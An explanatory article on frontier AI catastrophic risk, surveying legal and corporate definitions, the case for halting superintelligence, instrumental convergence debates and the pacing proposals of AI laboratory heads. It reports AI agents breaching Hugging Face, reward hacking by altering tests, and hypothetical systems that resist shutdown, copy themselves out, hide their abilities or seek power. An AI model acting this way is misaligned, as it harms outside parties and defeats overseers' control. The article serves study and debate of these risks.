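# Frontier AI risk and preparedness: the dispute over catastrophe and how laboratories plan for it

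## What frontier AI risk means and who disagrees about it

Frontier AI risk is the chance that the most capable AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale. The subject took its present shape in 2023, when researchers and company heads publicly warned of human extinction and AI developers first wrote rules for testing their own models for dangerous abilities. By early December 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had rated one of its models at the highest level of its cybersecurity scale, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were asking for shared limits on development. People who have worked on the question for years still disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it.

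### Frontier models and how developers build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Unlike a chess engine, a single frontier model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise contracts. To give courts a definition they could apply, the State of California's *SB 53* (2025) uses computing power as a proxy for capability. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of adjustment. The law requires a yearly review of that threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

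A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and code and have it predict each next piece. After each batch of predictions, a procedure shifts the weights slightly to make later predictions more accurate. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, the one in which the model gains its basic capabilities. A company that postpones pretraining therefore delays a whole generation of models.

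Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This makes models much better at long technical work, but developers can only reward what the grader measures. If a model makes the tests pass by altering them, and the grader misses it, training reinforces the cheating as well as the skill.

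The last step is deployment, and developers increasingly deploy models as agents. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Software carries out the model's chosen action, for example in a web browser or on a command line, and feeds the result back so the model can choose the next step. The loop can run for hours without anyone approving each action, so a mistake that would only produce a bad answer in a chatbot can delete a database. Developers also run agents inside their own companies, often before the public sees the model. California's definition of catastrophic risk therefore covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release.

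### How large a harm counts

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of large systems. Existential risk, a narrower category, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) likewise counts existential risk as one kind of catastrophic risk. The distinction matters because someone can think extinction extremely unlikely and still want strong protection against an engineered pandemic.

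OpenAI and Anthropic define catastrophe differently in their safety frameworks, the written rules that link dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework referred to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead uses the term "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples.

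California's legislators set a much lower threshold in SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

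Suppose that an agent running without supervision attacks a group of hospital networks, killing 200 people and causing $5 billion in property damage. California's definition would count this as a catastrophe. It would fall short of OpenAI's cut-off by a factor of at least ten on deaths and forty on money, though OpenAI notes that its safety measures also address smaller harms. Few people would say that the attack had destabilised global systems in Anthropic's sense. The meaning of a claim that a model poses "low catastrophic risk" therefore depends on which definition the speaker is using.

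### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route is misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to cause harm. In the standard example, someone with an undergraduate's training wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the practical skill, and a model helps them past failures that would otherwise have ended the attempt. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than without it. OpenAI measures uplift for such novices against the tools available in 2021. It sets a higher level for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, which it thinks could cause millions of deaths. Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, and few people want to start a pandemic, but one group might be enough if the pathogen spreads easily.

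Loss of control can occur without a malicious user. It begins with misalignment, when a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend, and is complete when humans can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests. The best-known early case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

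Bonta's phrase is looser than the definition above, and his count is an allegation in a lawsuit. OpenAI could still pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, so humans had not lost the power to stop them. The breach is evidence for the first half of the route, because agents did serious things to an outside organisation without their developer intending it. For the second half, a system would also have to escape or withstand correction. In 2023 OpenAI said this might involve a model that could copy itself out of the company's computers and survive on its own, perhaps adapting to attempts to shut it down.

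In the third route, humans lose their influence gradually, without any single disaster. Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI system draft its budget because the system writes better drafts than the staff do. A few years later the system also negotiates with other ministries' systems, because no official can follow exchanges at that speed, and the ministry stops hiring economists who could do the work. The minister still signs the budget and can legally reject it, but nobody in the ministry could write another. If the same thing happens in banks, armies and courts, people may lose their power while keeping their positions, even though nobody misused a model and the models followed their instructions.

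In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Some people doubt that losing control would be harmful. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described a view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the idea that humans should surrender free will to AI and has objected to the reporting.

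This third route also fits the official definitions poorly. California's law requires a single incident, and a slow transfer of power may never include one. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if its harm is measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of power might well be impossible to remedy, but it is hard to say what a test for it would measure. Anthropic's looser wording could cover it.

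Recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one, could speed up all of these developments. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could accelerate progress enough to make the other threats it lists develop very quickly.

### The positions and the questions that divide them

Many people who now disagree about AI risk once signed the same statement. The non-profit Center for AI Safety announced it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023). The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Statement on AI Extinction*,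 a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, also lists Amodei and executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes the absence of executives from Meta. The statement was easy to sign because it gave no probability, date or remedy, so the signatures are weak evidence that the signatories agreed on anything further.

Four positions now compete:

- Do not build it yet: nobody knows how to control superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so developers should not build it until someone does.
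- Build it carefully, at a controlled pace: the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so they should limit the speed of frontier development enough for safety work to keep up, a policy known as pacing.
- Treat AI as a normal technology: AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and people can manage its harms with institutions and methods they already know.
- Do not slow down: delay costs lives and prosperity and may hand the lead to hostile states, so restraint is more dangerous than progress.

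The boundaries between the listed positions are not always clear. Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's essay, would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which sounds like the first position, but they also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible. All three want development to continue under limits, while those who want a halt want developers to wait until someone has shown how to control superintelligence.

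Not every critic of pacing thinks that speed is safe. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they regulate. That complaint is about who gains from the rules, and it could be right even if the risks are as large as Amodei fears.

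Five questions do most of the work in separating the positions:

1. Can frontier models help people cause mass harm? If they add little to what textbooks and search engines already provide, the misuse route narrows and the case for treating AI as a normal technology gets stronger.
2. Will AI research automate itself and run ahead of control? Institutions that can cope with change over decades might fail if the same change took two years.
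3. Do models act against their developers' wishes, and would tests show it? Careful development relies on evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and a model that behaves differently under test would undermine them.
4. Do the developers' commitments hold under competition? A promise to wait is worth little if the company that keeps it loses its place to one that does not.
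5. How likely is catastrophe, and how should one act on uncertain odds? Two people can agree on everything above and still part here, because one of them will accept a small chance of disaster for the sake of new medicines and the other will not.

### Chronology

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
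- 18 December 2023: OpenAI followed with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, with effect from 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States; Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.
- August and September 2026: After the Hugging Face breach OpenAI began to rewrite its framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a first for any OpenAI model.
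- 12 September 2026: The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, by the account of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The same day Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

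## The case for not building superintelligence yet

The best-known opponents of building superintelligence think that the first one would probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, made that claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty makes a more qualified claim, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods". This leaves open that people might one day build superintelligence safely, so those who hold this position are calling for a delay and have to say what would need to change before it could end.

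### The argument in four premises

1. Training selects a system's behaviour without fixing its aims.
2. Most aims give a system reason to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
3. A system that far outclasses humans could succeed at both.
4. The first such failure may leave nobody able to try again.

The premise about aims rests on the fact that different aims can earn the same score in training. Suppose a company trains a system to keep a warehouse's stock records accurate, and scores it by the number of errors an automatic check reports. Training might produce a system that aims at accurate records, or one that aims at an error-free report. The two would behave identically until the system gained access to the checking software. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) describes machine learning as a process in which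 people search for systems that do well on a measurable test, without directly controlling or understanding those systems' objectives.

Making an AI more intelligent would not correct a bad goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to conclude that it should win. According to MIRI's *The problem* (2025), most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so not knowing its goal is no reason to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely.

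The premise about resources and shutdown is based on an idea Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to get them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In his example, an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove potential threats, and humans might be both a resource and a threat. The AI would not need to hate anyone to act this way. MIRI (2024) compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on the site of a planned car park.

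Carlsmith thinks AI is unlike other dangerous technology because a capable system whose plans depended on staying in operation would have a reason to work against the people trying to contain it. A melted-down reactor can poison a region, but nothing in the reactor works against the people cleaning it up.

MIRI's argument that such a system could win starts from the claim that AI progress has no ceiling at human level. Carlsmith gives physical reasons for this claim. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A system could also copy itself, and its copies could share information and coordinate better than groups of people do. It would not need robots at first, because it could pay, persuade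 or blackmail people to act for it.

People often support this premise by observing that the fate of chimpanzees depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison only suggestive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Humans can also shape the systems they train, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

The last premise turns a hard engineering problem into an argument for stopping. Aircraft became safe because engineers studied crashes and built better aircraft. MIRI's 2024 briefing calls the same approach to superintelligence "probably not survivable", arguing that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could act decisively. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He expects serious but containable failures to come first and to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as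 nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach looks like a small example of this.

Carlsmith himself grants, though, that a misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well for years after deployment, until openly seeking power became worth the risk. Correcting mistakes also takes time, and there would be less of it if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. Whether humanity gets a second try depends largely on how fast capabilities grow and whether dangerous behavior appears early.

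### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith also put a probability on a version of this argument. He split it into six claims about the world by 2070 and estimated how likely each was, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

| Claim, assuming those above it | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that model accurately what gaining power would do | 65% | 65% |
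| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
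| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two estimates of 40% lower the total the most. One concerns how hard it is to build safe systems. Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he thought developers might only need a system that does not seek power in the situations it actually encounters. He thought punishing visible power-seeking during training might help considerably with this. He also expected ordinary tests to expose many bad systems before release, unless the systems were actively deceptive.

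The other 40% is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that great damage leads to total defeat. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he did not think a loss of that size would necessarily lead to total defeat. Raising both estimates to 80% would bring the total to about 21%. For his other estimates, he argued that companies will want systems that can plan, though collections of narrow tools might do the work instead. Cautious developers may hold back a doubtful system, but he expected less responsible ones to deploy it and pressure the others to follow.

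In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total. He had never claimed much precision. Low and high values for the six estimates produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The total also depends on the date, because someone who now regards powerful planning systems and strong incentives to build them as certain would get almost 10% from his other four estimates.

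Critics often object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes any conclusion look unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra claim lowers the total. Six claims at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier claims have come true when they estimate the next one. If developers had deployed misaligned systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, the world would be in a worse state than most people picture. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false, since someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this last point and calls his total a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070.

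But a short argument can mislead in the opposite direction. "Superintelligence would have the wrong goals, so it would kill us" contains most of Carlsmith's steps, but someone who estimates its probability as a whole may not notice how many things have to go wrong. As a check, Carlsmith recast his six claims as three, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He said this did little to remove the bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

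The calculation is most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who takes Carlsmith's first two claims as given and thinks catastrophe 90% likely must assign the remaining four an average probability of about 97%, unless they believe in routes to disaster outside his list. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence, a more extreme case than the systems Carlsmith defined, and Carlsmith agrees that more advanced systems would raise his numbers. Even so, near-certainty of catastrophe requires almost everything on the list to go wrong.

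### Does power-seeking follow by default?

Philosophers have mostly attacked the premise about resources and shutdown. Bostrom argues that because resources would help an agent reach its goal, the agent will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow first objects that this does not follow. A billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail.

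To see what follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. He treats the desires as a random draw in which no possible future is favoured over any other. Offered any two actions, this agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow does find some biases:

- The agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance. An action's expected value is the sum of how much the agent desires each outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability p. If the desires are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected value has a standard deviation of σ√(Σp²). That is σ for an action with one certain outcome and σ/2 for an action with four equally likely ones. The more variable value is more often the highest on the menu, and also more often the lowest.
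- It leans towards actions that keep later choices open. Suppose it sees ten prizes one at a time and must either take the current prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will probably wait.
- In many decisions it leans towards keeping its present desires, since changing them would hand later choices to an agent that wants something else.

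Only the last of these is on Bostrom's list. Gallow shows that keeping choices open can conflict with survival. If walking away from a game of Russian roulette ends the game, while surviving a round brings another choice, an agent with random desires leans towards playing. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the item he accepts, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

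Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to Bostrom. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result is a set of probabilities over final outcomes. If one position offers every result that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and may accept some risk to get it. Survival usually offers more options than destruction, because a surviving agent can generally do nothing, as a destroyed agent must, but can also act.

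Real choices are seldom that simple, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where a good result is certain, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is one half instead of one third, so which position gives more power depends on what the agent wants.

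Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because they allow their agents to care about different things. Gallow's agent may care about its own actions as well as their results, so it might dislike interrupting its calculation of pi to seize a power station. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes. Developers train models both to reach results and to refuse certain actions, so real systems fit neither picture exactly. Tarsney grants that an agent could have a strong aversion to seeking power, but thinks someone who knows nothing about its preferences should consider an attraction to power just as likely.

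Tarsney's most important finding for the case against superintelligence is that an agent has a strong reason to seek extreme power if it has a good chance of getting it, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would serve almost every goal. The same reasoning supports few predictions in a world of many rivals, where nobody can get close to total control and trying is dangerous. The premise about resources therefore depends heavily on the premise that the system could win, which makes it weak as a general law about AI agents but much stronger for the kind of system that MIRI fears.

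Even then, a reason to gain power might not be strong enough to lead to catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of foreigners. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that agents have several goals, and that someone has to show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's complete disempowerment in order to gain power. A little concern for people might prevent extinction, though it might not be enough to keep people in charge.

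The mathematics also assumes that goals are random, but training does not assign goals at random. Gallow remarks that a system trained for a task seems more likely to have that task as a goal than something arbitrary. Tarsney, who defends only the premise about power, says it is unclear how hard alignment will be. MIRI's argument requires training to miss its target often enough, and by enough, for the errors to be deadly in a superintelligence. No theorem about random goals can show that, and the behavior of trained models is better evidence.

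### Losing control without a hostile system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate argument that does not depend on misaligned aims, secret plans or seizures of power. Kulveit and colleagues say their worry matches a risk Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023, in which competition pushes institutions to hand control to AI systems gradually. A company that automates its internal decisions can act faster than one that waits for its managers. It can also close deals faster with other automated companies than with companies run by people, so it comes to prefer automated partners. If this goes on until automated industries can supply everything they need from one another, they form an economy that no longer needs humans, and in Critch and Russell's account this ends in human extinction.

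A government that depends on income tax has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came instead from a few automated industries, citizens would still have the vote, but the government could ignore them without going broke. Employers who do not need workers have less reason to listen to them. Conscripts have sometimes refused orders to fire on a crowd, which an army of machines cannot do.

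People could anticipate this outcome and legislate against it, for example by taxing automated firms or reserving certain decisions for humans. Competition makes this difficult, since a country that keeps its officials involved in decisions may lose business, or a war, to one that does not. This argument therefore assumes that competition will defeat deliberate collective choice, which is a premise about politics rather than about the inner workings of AI systems. That premise might be false, because countries do sometimes restrain themselves together, and here they could see what they needed to restrain.

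*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled after machines had taken over clerical work but before they could run factories and power grids, the process would stop with humans still necessary. An agreement to halt AI development might have the same effect, but only if it came early enough. A ban on superintelligence alone might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because systems no smarter than a capable official might be enough to cause it.

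### What the holders ask for

Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, the *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a remedy. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released the statement in October 2025. By 26 July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence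 For Now*.

A person can sign the Statement without thinking catastrophe is likely. Its preamble lists economic obsolescence and lost liberties alongside extinction, and a signatory might believe only that the public should decide whether to take the risk. The Statement makes the two conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but does not say that meeting them would be enough. It also does not specify who would declare a consensus, how large a minority of scientists could block it, or whether public consent means a vote in one country or agreement across the world.

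*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and malicious use. People would keep access to today's safe applications. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Limiting scale alone would not be enough if researchers kept finding more efficient methods, because developers could eventually build a forbidden system with a permitted amount of computing power.

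The halt has to be international because the argument applies to whoever builds superintelligence first. If one careful company stopped, the danger would come from its competitors. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the limits, citing arms-control agreements as precedents. He acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless computing from dangerous computing, and the whole plan may depend on their ability to do so.

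Proposals of this kind go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Another is MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration. They wrote a version of it after members of both houses of the US Congress, among others, asked MIRI what legislation would help.

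The Statement and MIRI's agreement set different conditions for resuming development. Under the Statement, superintelligence needs the public's consent even if scientists agree that it is safe. Scher and colleagues would let development resume only once the risks themselves are removed, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build. If alignment turned out to be unsolvable, their halt would never end.

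## The case for building it carefully and at a controlled pace

A halt with no end date would also delay any benefits from such systems, which the heads of the leading laboratories expect to be large. Amodei and Altman therefore prefer pacing to a halt, and Hassabis has also backed pacing.

### What intelligence would speed up

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The mechanism behind this forecast comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He kept that definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Developers could run millions of copies of such a model, each working faster than a person, and Amodei compares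 the result to a country of geniuses.

Amodei then applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence, asking how much a bit more of it would add. An extra tractor adds little to a farm that has run out of land, and extra intelligence likewise adds little where something else is scarce. He thinks the return varies by field and task, so he rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world at once and the view that it would add very little.

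In medicine, Amodei expects the largest gains to come from AI deciding which experiments to run, inventing methods, and finding uses for existing knowledge. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. If delays like that come from a shortage of talented people with time to look, a large supply of AI researchers would shorten them. In Amodei's account, the AI would analyse data and also direct the research programme, instructing lab robots or human staff.

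Other steps would hardly speed up. Cells divide and animals age at their own rate, and a trial to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to run for five years. Some data do not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws restrict experiments on people. Intelligence can eventually get around some of these limits. For example, many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect any effect. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so doubling a drug's effect cuts it to about a quarter.

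Amodei guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. This tenfold speed-up is much smaller than millions of fast copies of an AI might suggest. He based the estimate on his judgement as a former biologist, without a formal model. Because his definition of powerful AI requires only systems somewhat more capable than the best humans, the medical argument gives little support for building systems far beyond that level.

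In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) claims that what people will do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity. He adds that a good outcome is not guaranteed, because a small group could end up holding the power.

### Why a careful company would take part

Large benefits do not explain why someone who fears that AI might cause a catastrophe should help build it. Amodei says this question haunted him before he founded Anthropic. His answer starts from the claim that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, how they test its safeguards, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed, as people sometimes suggest. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but thinks the right choices could make it very small.

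Several companies and states can build powerful AI, so on this view a careful company that abstained would leave the field to less careful ones. A careful company can also influence the others by taking part. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and some job candidates choose Anthropic because it has adopted a responsible practice. Amodei asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he does not say how many practices have spread this way.

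OpenAI took a similar position earlier, in its 2018 Charter, which held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the outcome because advocacy alone would not be enough. To avoid a race, the Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, added that releasing models early lets people learn from weaker versions while the stakes are low, which makes it less likely that humanity will have only one chance to get things right. This argument directly answers MIRI's claim that the first serious failure may be the last, but it works only if weak systems fail in similar ways to strong ones.

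### The turn towards pacing

OpenAI's leaders suggested a deliberate limit on speed as early as 2023, writing in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world might agree to cap the annual growth of frontier capability. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense at that time because nobody could say how to use the extra months. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

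In 2024 he had also assumed that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence would keep the effect of this recursive self-improvement smaller than people might imagine. By the summer of 2026 people inside the companies were more concerned. In July more than 1,300 employees across all the US frontier companies signed an open letter to the government, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis by Fist and Khan for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace" AI.

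The letter's signatories asked only for the ability to slow down. Fist and Khan think even that request depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They consider the first two uncertain and recommend preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

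Amodei went further in September and gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. The agents did little damage, but he argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

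His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
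3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He would use the time gained for alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and longer testing. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want the extra time to let China overtake the United States, so he also wants limits on the sale of advanced chips and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

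According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, all expressed support soon after. They were agreeing with a general direction, which committed them to little, though Altman did promise to admit embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right".

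### Amodei's proposed law and waiting periods

Voluntary standards were partly a way of coping with slow legislatures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, he set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

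Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that public agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block their training or deployment. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed. A company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

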